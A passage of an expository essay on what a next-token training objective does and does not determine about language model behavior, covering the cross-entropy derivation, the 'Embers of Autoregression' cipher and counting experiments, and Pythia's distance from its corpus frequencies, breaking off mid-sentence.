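# Underdetermination and idealization problems in predicting behavior from a training objective

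## What a training objective specifies

A training objective, or loss, is the number that a training procedure gradually reduces. For large language models, it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. People often use this fact to draw conclusions about behavior. For example, they argue that a model must repeat popular misconceptions because they are popular, or that it must have learned some grammar because grammar helps with prediction. All such claims depend on what we can predict about a model's behavior from its training objective alone.

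A short algebraic derivation shows that a training objective determines the best possible output on inputs that occur in training, but leaves the output on other inputs open. Drawing conclusions about an actual model from this takes further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

### How next-token training works

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the vocabulary is the model's finite list of tokens. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the context "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The network first computes a score for each token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results,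 so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

During training, the right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and it is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss.

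Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that its output depends on. For each batch of text, it works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Course slides from Wellesley College compare this to finding the way down into a river canyon by looking for the steepest downward slope and following it. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), it has just one minimum, and gradient descent will reach it from any starting point, but neural networks have no such guarantee. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that different optimizers, or versions of the update rule, can lead the same network to minima that differ in kind.

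The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. Its support is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. The architecture is the network's layers, the connections between them and the functions they apply.

Even a large amount of text leaves some questions unsettled. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophical account of how language models pick out the words that matter, gives the simple example of two tokens that always occur together in the training data. The data cannot show which of them makes the difference, or whether the pair works as a single expression. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well. Architecture, optimizer and initialization (the parameter values at the start of training) all contribute to it.

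Two experiments show that the data and the loss formula do not determine the outcome alone. Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), trained over 6,000 small language models and compared, among other things, two standard activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values. One did better on natural language and code, the other on mathematics. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks from the same initial parameter values on the same sequence of image tasks with different optimizers, and the networks' internal representations ended up with different effective dimensions. Neither experiment compared networks at equal loss, so neither isolates inductive bias as a tie-breaker. How much the bias matters also depends on how much freedom the model has. In a polynomial-fitting example in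 *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), changing the inductive bias did not affect the best test error while the model had too few parameters to fit the data freely, but did once it had more than enough.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict web text, is only the first stage of training a deployed chatbot. Jurafsky and Martin describe two more. Instruction tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but switches to text made of instructions and suitable responses. Preference alignment uses reinforcement learning or other reward-based methods to favor responses that people marked as better. The algebra below also applies to instruction tuning, with a new training distribution, but not to training on rewards.

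### What the lowest loss requires

Fix a single context. Let p(w) be the true probability that token w comes next in the training distribution, and q(w) the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected loss on this context is the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Since −log q(w) equals −log p(w) + log [p(w)/q(w)], averaging both terms with the weights p(w) gives

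H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(w) log p(w), is the entropy of the data, which is the loss that remains even for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) calls it the irreducible loss for this reason. The second term is the KL divergence from data to model, which is the expected extra loss, in nats, from predicting with q when p is true.

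The KL divergence is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, −KL = Σ p(w) log [q(w)/p(w)] is at most Σ q(w) − Σ p(w), where both sums run over the tokens with p(w) > 0. Over those tokens, the p(w) add up to one and the q(w) add up to at most one, so the difference is at most zero. Because log x equals x − 1 only at x = 1, KL is zero only when q equals p. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives the same identity for whole sequences instead of single tokens.

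What remains is to average over contexts. If context s has probability P(s) in the training distribution, then

expected loss = Σ P(s) × [entropy of the next token after s + KL divergence after s].

This average is the population loss, the loss over the whole distribution. A minimizer, a model that reaches the lowest possible loss, must bring the KL term to zero wherever P(s) is positive. The unique minimizer is therefore the true conditional distribution for every context in the support, a result that *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states as a proposition.

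Take a context that token A follows 70% of the time and token B follows 30% of the time. The formula gives these losses:

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 100% and 0% | infinite | infinite |

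Being good at predicting the next token, as cross-entropy measures it, means assigning accurate probabilities to every continuation, including the less likely one. The model in the last row always picks the most likely token. It is right 70% of the time, the highest accuracy possible here, but its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a continuation that occurs 30% of the time.

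The table also leaves out how a token is chosen from the probabilities, which the objective does not specify. With the perfect 70/30 model, plain random sampling produces B 30% of the time. Greedy decoding, which Jurafsky and Martin define as always taking the most probable token, never produces B. Their temperature sampling divides the scores by a constant before the softmax, and at a temperature of 0.5 this model would produce B about 16% of the time. So three products built on the same minimizer can behave quite differently, even in a context where the objective fully determines the probabilities.

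The factor P(s) matters just as much. Suppose the A-or-B context makes up one in a million of all contexts in the training distribution. Then moving from 70/30 to 60/40 raises the population loss by about 0.00000002 nats. If the context never occurs, P(s) is zero and the context adds nothing to the loss, whether the model assigns 70/30, all its probability to A, or all of it to a nonsensical token.

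### The sample and the distribution behind it

Nobody can compute the population loss of a language model trained on human text, because the true probabilities are unknown. Training lowers the empirical loss, which is the average loss over the sample of text the developers collected and has a different minimizer from the population loss.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyzes the loss on the training sample. He groups the sample by distinct context and records how often each token followed each one. After "She is excellent at her role as a", for instance, the sample might contain "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" and "mother", each with its own frequency. The empirical loss splits as before into an entropy and a KL divergence, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. It reaches its lower bound only if the model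 matches those frequencies exactly. A softmax network with finite parameters can't do this, because it gives a nonzero probability even to tokens that never followed the context. It can at best approach the bound as its parameters grow without limit.

A toy corpus from an earlier draft chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025) illustrates this copying. It has three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". For a model that sees only the previous word, the empirical minimizer after "I" assigns a probability of two thirds to "am" and one third to "do", matching the counts. "Walden" never appears in the corpus, so the counts after it give zero divided by zero, and every prediction fits the sample equally well. This is normal for long contexts, because people keep writing new sentences and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, even the entire web is too small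 to give good counts for whole sentences.

Copying the sample frequencies can also do harm in contexts that appear in the sample. Suppose the 70/30 context appears ten times, eight times followed by A and twice by B. The empirical minimizer assigns 80/20. Its loss on the sample is 0.500 nats, compared with 0.592 for a model that assigns 60/40, but the 60/40 model has the lower population loss, 0.632 compared with 0.639. If the context appears only once, followed by A, the empirical minimizer assigns A a probability of 1 and its population loss is infinite.

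"Unseen" therefore covers two situations. A new sentence about Walden Pond is absent from the sample but may well lie in the support of the training distribution. The correct answer is then the true conditional distribution, which the empirical loss does not supply. If a network predicts well on that sentence, its inductive bias has led it to generalize from similar contexts. For a context outside the support, no correct answer exists, and more data of the same kind would not create one.

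A trained network is neither minimizer. Saunshi and colleagues write that one cannot hope to reach the population optimum in practice because of limits in optimization (gradient descent may stop short), statistics (the sample is finite) and expressivity (the architecture may be unable to represent the true distribution). *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) similarly divides the remaining KL divergence into an optimization error and the smallest divergence that any model of the given class could achieve. The population minimizer is the only one of these objects that nobody has ever run, but most informal arguments from the training objective are about it.

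### Outputs, new inputs and mechanisms

A training objective is most useful for predicting a model's output on familiar inputs, those that are common in the training distribution. On these inputs, the minimizer's output is well defined, and a model with low loss must be close to it on average. But that output depends on the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence opening "The professor said that", and note that a model trained on text where "he" repeatedly comes next might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. Cross-entropy doesn't specify the pronoun, so predicting it requires knowing or guessing what the training text says.

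Outputs on unfamiliar inputs are much harder to predict. The loss does not constrain outputs on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, as *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) proves and then tests on trained networks. Outputs on very rare inputs are nearly as unconstrained, since errors there add almost nothing to the loss. Yet people often ask about these inputs, for example when they want to know how a system will handle a request unlike most of its training text.

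The training objective also doesn't specify the internal algorithm. Another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is "The square root of 4 is", where the next word is "2". One network might store the sentence as a fact, while another might use a procedure that works for square roots in general. If both give the same probabilities on every context in the support, their losses are identical. They could be told apart only by testing an input outside the support, such as one with an unusual number, or by examining the networks' internals.

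Teleological analysis predicts a system's behavior from the problem that training or evolution shaped it to solve. It faces three objections. First, trained models are not optimal solutions, so treating them as optimal is an idealization that can fail in exactly the cases where the prediction matters. Second, many models that differ in behavior or internal mechanism can reach the same loss, so the objective and the data together may not determine either one. This is the underdetermination problem. Third, the training data define the problem more than the loss function does, because the same loss function has a different minimizer when applied to different text.

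## The case for predicting behavior from the training problem

Teleological analysis comes from cognitive science. Researchers could not tell what a brain was computing just by studying its cells, so some started from the problem the brain has to solve. Supporters think the method also works for language models, and they have run experiments to test it.

### From vision and memory to language models

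The approach takes much of its vocabulary from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) describes the nervous system at four nearly independent levels: the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms that the algorithms use, and the hardware. Marr wrote that, in general, the problem determines the nature of the computation, while the mechanisms depend on the available hardware. His later work has three levels, from top to bottom: the computational theory, the algorithm and its representations, and the hardware. Marr's *Representing Visual Information* explains that the computational theory covers what a system computes and why, while the algorithm level covers how.

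In *Vision*, Marr (1982) gives the example of stereopsis, the perception of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. He argues that studying neurons alone cannot explain it, because a researcher must also understand the constraints that make the problem solvable. One constraint is uniqueness, meaning that a feature in the left eye's image should match at most one feature in the right eye's.

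Marr's levels organize an explanation but don't by themselves predict anything. The psychologist John Anderson developed a procedure that does, called rational analysis. Anderson's *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) has the researcher specify the system's goals, the structure of its environment and its computational constraints, and then work out what behavior would be optimal. The book applies the method to memory, categorization, causal inference and problem solving. In the case of memory, if facts that a person has not needed for a long time are less likely to be needed tomorrow, an efficient memory should make them harder to retrieve, and forgetting should track the falling probability that a fact will be needed. Anderson's *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991, online 2011) stresses that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment and not from assumptions about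 how the mind is built.

If a prediction fails, the researcher revises the description of the problem and tries again. This makes rational analysis of people hard to refute, because nobody can look up what human memory is for, and a new guess about its goal may make the theory fit the results. Researchers have much less freedom to do this with language models, because the models' developers wrote down the loss function and chose the training text, even if outsiders often can't inspect that text.

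R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao, Dan Friedman, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths, all then at Princeton, brought the method to language models. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested two models, and the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (2024), extended the work to five. Autoregression here means next-word prediction, and the embers are the traces it leaves in a model's performance on other tasks.

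They adapt Anderson's scheme by dividing the training problem into the training task (what the system learns to do), the training distribution and the architecture. For a standard language model, these are next-word prediction, Internet text and a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. So the method, as its main proponents define it, considers the training data and architecture as well as the loss function.

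Two analogies from biology show what proponents of this approach hope to gain. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and must find them again months later. Knowing this, someone could correctly guess that they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on stored seeds. The second analogy concerns a flaw, human back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and using it to walk upright strains the spine. Next-word predictors might have similar flaws when people use them to solve equations or decode messages.

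### The Bayesian derivation

The running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Puzzle forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. Decoding is deterministic, so each ciphertext has exactly one correct answer, and how common that answer is in English should make no difference.

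McCoy and colleagues treat the model's job as finding the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it does not affect the ranking. The best output therefore maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate accounts for the input. The second, the prior, is how probable the candidate is as a piece of text, regardless of the input.

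The effect of the prior is easiest to see by comparing the correct answer c with a rival r:

P(c | input) / P(r | input) = [P(input | c) / P(input | r)] × [P(c) / P(r)].

In a deterministic task, the true likelihood of every wrong answer is zero. The first ratio is then infinite and the prior cannot change the result, so output probability would not affect a model with the exact likelihood. But a trained network rarely has exact estimates. It will give some wrong answers a likelihood above zero, and the prior can then affect the result.

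One of the test sentences was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 answered "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by one letter in rot-13. Suppose a model estimates that the ciphertext is 1,000 times as likely under "chanted" as under "changed". If the sentence with "changed" is 10 times as probable in ordinary text, the correct answer is still favored by 100 to 1. If it is 10,000 times as probable, the wrong answer is favored by 10 to 1.

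This leads to the prediction about output probability, that accuracy should be higher when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task is deterministic. The other two predictions come from asking when the likelihood estimates will be poor.

One such case is a rare task. Task probability is the chance that a random sample of text illustrates the task, and it determines how many examples of the task appear in training. Decoding a shift cipher takes the same steps for a shift of 12 (rot-12) as for a shift of 13 (rot-13), but rot-13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text. A model should therefore have noisier estimates for rot-12 and make more mistakes on it.

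Estimates may also be poor for rare inputs. A model has probably seen the rot-13 version of "time" more often than that of "emit", so it may convert "time" more reliably. McCoy and colleagues expect input probability to have a weaker effect than output or task probability. It should matter only when a model has to learn the answer for each input separately, and neural networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble familiar ones. Output probability should matter whenever the model is at all unsure of the answer, which is most of the time. Task probability should also matter routinely, because it is harder for a network to transfer a skill to a new task than to handle a new example of a familiar task.

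The derivation predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, because the size depends on how wrong the likelihood estimates are, and nobody has measured that error independently. The authors expect other ways of modeling text to have similar effects, so the derivation isn't specific to next-word prediction.

### How the experiments worked

The journal version tested 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The eleven tasks were decoding and encoding shift ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing word order, swapping each article with the word before it, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, applying a linear function, multiplication, a keyboard cipher and recalling birthdays.

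McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that were hard enough for the models to make mistakes, since perfect scores wouldn't show what makes a task harder. Most of the tasks also have a simple procedure that works equally well for common and rare cases. For example, a person can decode any shift cipher by counting back through the alphabet, whatever the size of the shift.

To vary probability, the researchers built three sets of 100 sentences. The high-probability sentences came from Global Voices, a news service. For the medium set, they used the language model RoBERTa to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. For the low set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, keeping the first and last in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing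 own?" They estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older model.

The statistical tests generally controlled for input and output length, and for output probability when studying input probability, or vice versa. Language models process tokens rather than letters, so poor spelling might have explained failures on ciphers. In the preprint, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words.

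All models ran at a temperature of 0, which is effectively greedy decoding. This is close to the assumption that the system returns its most probable output, though choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable complete answer. The models had also been trained further on instructions or human preferences, which is a larger gap between the theory and the test. The researchers left this stage out of their analysis because it is much shorter than pretraining, and they conjecture that it has less influence.

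GPT-4's results in the preprint give an idea of the size of the effects:

| What varied | Task | More probable condition | Less probable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing word order | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Output | Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Acronyms from first or second letters | 76% | 3% |
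| Task | Encoding Pig Latin or an invented variant | 39% | 13% |
| Task | Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula or an arbitrary one | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Recalling birthdays | 99% | 23% |

### Probable and improbable answers

Output probability had a statistically significant effect in every combination of model and task except two. Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on shift ciphers in all conditions, so no difference could appear, and Claude 3 was not significantly worse at forming rare acronyms than common ones. GPT-4's drop in accuracy ranged from 9 percentage points on acronyms to 81 on article swapping. The manipulations differed in strength, though, because even the rare acronyms were real words, while the least probable sentences were scrambled. Article swapping also leaves most of the text unchanged,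 so the effect of output probability is hard to separate from that of input probability. Extra experiments in the preprint suggested that output probability matters more.

The mistakes are better evidence for the derivation than the scores, because a system could find odd sentences hard for many reasons. In one test, the researchers replaced one word in each common sentence with a similar but implausible one, then enciphered the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned the ordinary sentence, which is the mistake the Bayesian account predicts, more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility".

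It also predicts that when a model can barely do the task, the prior alone should determine the output, because the likelihood is about the same for every candidate. On messages with a shift of 10, GPT-4 often produced well-known sayings unrelated to the input. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

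A preference for common text can't explain some errors. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues think that words about ciphers in the instructions influenced the answer.

The researchers used counting to compare the method with a more obvious theory, that longer lists are harder to count. Longer lists were harder, but accuracy also jumped at round numbers, which appear more often in text. GPT-4's accuracy in counting words correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in a web corpus (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70, both in absolute value). The figures for Claude 3 were 0.85 and 0.66, and Llama 3 was the only model that did not show this pattern. The researchers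 also paired numbers with close neighbors that were at most half as common, keeping average size equal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both better at counting to the more common numbers.

### Common and rare tasks

The clearest test of task probability used every shift from 1 to 25. In C4, a large collection of web text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and forums use 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three and below 3% on all the others. It decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The difficulty of counting through the alphabet would not predict such a low score for a shift of 2 when the score for a shift of 3 is so high.

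Claude 3, by contrast, did well on some of the rare shifts, although its accuracy still peaked at 13. McCoy and colleagues take its success on rare shifts as a sign of a more general decoding strategy. Claude 3 and GPT-4 were both Transformers that learned to predict mostly Internet text, so a description of the training problem at this level of detail applies to both. We can use it to correctly predict the peak they share, but not that one of them would generalize further.

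GPT-4 also did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not released the training data. Whenever the true distribution is secret, either the theory or the substitute corpus could be at fault for a failed prediction.

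Pig Latin allowed a finer comparison. Speakers move the first consonants of a word to the end and add "-ay", but they disagree about words that start with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, another large text collection, the researchers found 68 uses of the "-way" convention, 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". They also tested "-say", which they did not find there. GPT-4's encoding accuracy rose with frequency, from 23% to 42% across the four versions found there, although the rules differ by at most one letter per word. Frequency had a significant effect on encoding for every model except Llama 3. It had a significant effect on decoding only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

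The preprint's sorting experiment included a comparison where the theory predicts no difference. Alphabetical order comes up in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, descending order comes up about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4's scores were 80% and 82%. If models simply found any backward order difficult, GPT-4 should also have scored much lower on descending numbers.

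Overall, the models did better on the common version in all seven pairs of tasks, but not every model did so on every pair. Llama 3's small advantage on the Celsius formula was not significant, and Gemini 1.0 did poorly on both formulas. Several other null results came from models that scored close to zero on both versions. Wu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern on a different set of tasks. The models they tested did worse at familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as predicting the output of Python code in a version of the language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

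### Common and rare inputs

As predicted, input probability mattered least. For GPT-4, it had no significant effect on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. On counting, two of the four combinations of model and material showed a small effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted, which McCoy and colleagues could not explain.

The prediction was that input probability would matter only sometimes, so a mixed result would fit it fairly well. The birthday task made the prediction more precise. No rule leads from a person's name to a date of birth, so a model has to learn each answer separately, and rare inputs should therefore lower its accuracy. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least mentioned. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 9%.

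Another comparison uses the fact that encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, since the alphabet has 26 letters and applying the cipher twice restores the original text. Encoding turns ordinary English into improbable strings, and decoding does the reverse. On common sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% when the English was the output and 21% when it was the input. For reversing word order, which also undoes itself, the scores were 97% and 86%. In both tasks, accuracy followed the probability of the output more than that of the input.

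### What the researchers do not claim

Their main predictions have the comparative form "X is harder than Y", not "a language model can't do X". This is why the researchers mostly used plain prompts, even though they knew that asking a model to reason step by step could raise its scores. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4 decoded many more shift cipher messages, but common shifts and probable sentences were still easier. A later model that solves every case would not refute the comparative claim, but it would make it much less useful. We would need separate evidence to know whether newer reasoning models still show these effects.

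The preprint contains one absolute prediction. Because a language model has no keyboard to look at, the researchers expected it to fail at a cipher that replaces each letter with the one to its right on the keyboard. GPT-4 scored 0%, even with a step-by-step prompt, and only 12% when they gave it a table showing which letter replaces which. The researchers nevertheless concluded that such tasks are difficult but not impossible, because text contains enough information to learn a keyboard layout.

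Their derivation is at Marr's computational level. It describes the problem, and from that description they expect a model to behave like a system that solves the problem by Bayes' rule. They don't claim that the model actually computes a prior and a likelihood, because it may produce the same behavior in some other way. So evidence that a model contains no separate prior would not count against them, and we can learn little from their results about the algorithm the model uses.

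They also don't expect the method to explain everything. They note that explanations from purpose in biology can be incomplete or misleading, and they cite Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's 1979 criticism of the habit of explaining traits as adaptations. They make no firm claims about people, since they did not give the tasks to human subjects. They suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than the models but would sometimes make the same mistakes, such as reading an implausible sentence as a more plausible one.

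### Finding tests that others would miss

The method is useful in practice because it suggests experiments that few people would otherwise think of. To test whether a model can decode rot-13, an evaluator would probably encipher a sample of normal sentences and count the correct answers. That sample would include hardly any improbable sentences. A careful evaluator might add cases with punctuation, or letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet, but would have little reason to add scrambled sentences. The evaluator would therefore not notice that GPT-4's accuracy drops from 51% on probable sentences to 13% on improbable ones.

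Tests designed for people have a similar weakness. Many of their questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that answers correctly will look human whatever its method. Wrong answers could reveal a difference in method, but the test designers chose questions that expose human mistakes. McCoy and colleagues want to keep these tests and add others based on what is known about how the system came about.

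Predicting behavior from the training problem also requires no access to the model's parameters and no prior search through its errors. McCoy and colleagues compare it to "analyzing the factory in which the box was produced", as opposed to opening the box or observing what comes out of it. Asking GPT-4 how hard it found the questions would not have helped predict its errors. After each of fifteen wrong answers on counting, article swapping and a rare cipher, they asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1, the easiest rating, every time.

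## The objection that trained models are not optimal

Arguments from the training objective usually describe the model that minimizes the loss, and no trained language model does that. Such arguments rely on the assumption that a model trained to lower its loss ends up doing roughly what the lowest loss requires. But the loss is an average over a huge number of contexts, so a model can come close to the minimum overall and still be far from optimal in the one context someone cares about.

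A finite sample, a network with too little capacity, and optimization that stops short of a good solution all keep a model away from the population minimizer. People also use models on inputs unlike the training text, where the loss did little or nothing to constrain the output. The remedy depends on the cause. More text helps when the sample is too small, and a bigger network helps when capacity is too low, but neither is sure to help when gradient descent misses a solution that the network could represent.

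### Mistakes that an exact model would not make

The objection applies to the best evidence for teleological analysis, the effect of probability on deterministic tasks such as decoding a cipher. In the derivation by McCoy and colleagues, probability affects these tasks only because a model's likelihood estimates are inexact. They are therefore predicting the errors of an imperfect model, and the prediction depends on how inexact its estimates are.

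Suppose a wrong but common sentence has 1,000 times the prior probability of the correct one. Call the model's likelihood for the wrong sentence, as a fraction of its likelihood for the correct one, the leak. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the wrong sentence are 1,000 times the leak. If these are the only two candidates, the results are:

| Leak | Odds | Probability of the correct sentence |
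|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 to 1 for the wrong sentence | 9% |
| 0.1% | Even | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 to 1 for the correct sentence | 91% |
| 0.001% | 100 to 1 for the correct sentence | 99% |
| 0 | No chance of the wrong sentence | 100% |

A system that returns its most probable sentence would get this message wrong every time with a leak of 1%, and right every time with a leak of 0.001%. Two systems with these different leaks could have the same training objective. Cross-entropy penalizes any leak that the true distribution doesn't have, so training pushes the leak down, but we can't infer from the objective alone how small it gets.

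In preliminary tests by McCoy and colleagues, two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored 0% on most of the tasks, too low to show any trend. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on almost all of them. All of these models were first trained to predict the next word. The probability effect shows up only in models that get some answers right and others wrong, and nobody could have worked out from the loss function which models those would be.

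An optimal model may also show part of the leak. People who encipher messages by hand make mistakes, so real web text occasionally pairs a ciphertext with a sentence that differs by one letter from the correct decryption, and the true likelihood of a near miss is slightly above zero. To know how much of a model's leak this explains, we would have to count the mistakes in the training text.

### How close real models come to the minimizer

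Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured the gap for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training text, so Izzo could count what followed a given context in the whole corpus. He compared those frequencies, which are the empirical minimizer, with the model's probabilities using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. For example, a model that assigns 60/40 where the data has 70/30 is at a distance of 0.1.

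Izzo drew about 84,000 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens, balanced as far as possible by length and by how often they occur. Contexts drawn at random would have been nearly useless, because almost any string of 20 or more tokens occurs only once. For 20% of the contexts in his sample, the match was almost perfect, with a distance of at most 0.0056. The 20% applies to this balanced sample, not to ordinary text.

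Agreement generally rose with model size and with training. The 12-billion-parameter model was an exception on average, but only because of one-token contexts. The developers had also initialized the two largest models incorrectly. The closest matches were mostly templates and code, which repeat many times and always continue the same way.

A noticeable group of contexts still had a distance close to 1 after training. Most of these are weak evidence against the models. Among the worst-matched 10%, the median context occurred twice in the corpus. The context "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurred once, so the empirical minimizer gives the word that followed it a probability of 1. The largest model spread its probability about as widely as an even choice among 470 tokens, which is surely closer to the truth about English. By departing from the empirical minimizer here, the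 model probably gets closer to the population minimizer.

Errors are harder to explain away in a smaller group of contexts that each occur at least 10,000 times and have many possible continuations. For example, the markup tag `<type>` occurs 18,562 times. What follows it varies about as much as an even choice among 47 tokens, but the largest model's prediction was as spread out as an even choice among 970. For frequent contexts in this model, the variety of real continuations had a correlation of 0.81 with the distance between the model's predictions and the real distribution. The model predicted better when contexts were longer.

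However, the model may have had less training on these contexts than the counts suggest. Pythia was trained on windows of 2,048 tokens, so a short string appeared with nothing before it only at the start of a window. A string that occurs 18,562 times would appear there about nine times, and in the other cases the model could use earlier text for its predictions.

This detail raises the question of which minimizer to compare a model with. Read literally, the training loss covers only contexts that begin at the start of a window. Izzo calculated the frequencies for those contexts separately, which gives the exact minimizer of the loss that the developers computed. The models matched these frequencies less well than they matched the frequencies from the whole corpus, partly because there are about 2,000 times fewer examples to count and partly because the networks treat a string much the same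 wherever it begins. When Izzo recounted using contexts that begin 1 or 1,024 tokens into the window, the distances hardly changed.

Izzo also tested two explanations for the remaining gap. One is that the model's output has limited capacity. The model with 2.8 billion parameters computes every token's score from a list of 2,560 numbers, which restricts the combinations of predictions it can make. But when he fitted such lists directly to the corpus frequencies, they matched far better than any real model did. So this restriction doesn't seem to be the cause, although he fitted only the contexts in his sample, which is much easier than fitting the whole corpus.

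The other explanation is chance, since each training run starts from random parameters and sees the text in a random order. He compared models of the same size from different runs. With 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other more than a run typically differed from the data. At the two larger sizes he tested, the runs were closer to one another than to the data. Most of the difference between these larger models and the minimizer is therefore not random. Training leads them to similar solutions that don't minimize the loss, and we would need to know about the network and the training process, as well as the loss, to predict those solutions.

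### A puzzle that next-token training fails to solve

Izzo's comparison covers single tokens in text from the models' training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a much worse failure on new examples of a simple puzzle. In the puzzle, several paths lead out from a central node and never meet. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the central node and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from the center to the goal.

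*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example in which node 4 is the center and the paths are 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6. If the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. This is easy to find by working backward, because the only link into 7 comes from 2 and the only link into 2 comes from 8. Each puzzle uses new random labels, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

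Every puzzle has exactly one answer, so the true conditional distribution gives the right node a probability of 1 at each step. A next-token predictor can represent this distribution, because the probability of any sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The population minimizer would therefore solve every puzzle. Someone reasoning from the objective would expect the trained model to succeed, especially as the test puzzles came from the same distribution as the training puzzles.

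Standard training uses teacher forcing, which means that the network predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training then goes wrong in this way:

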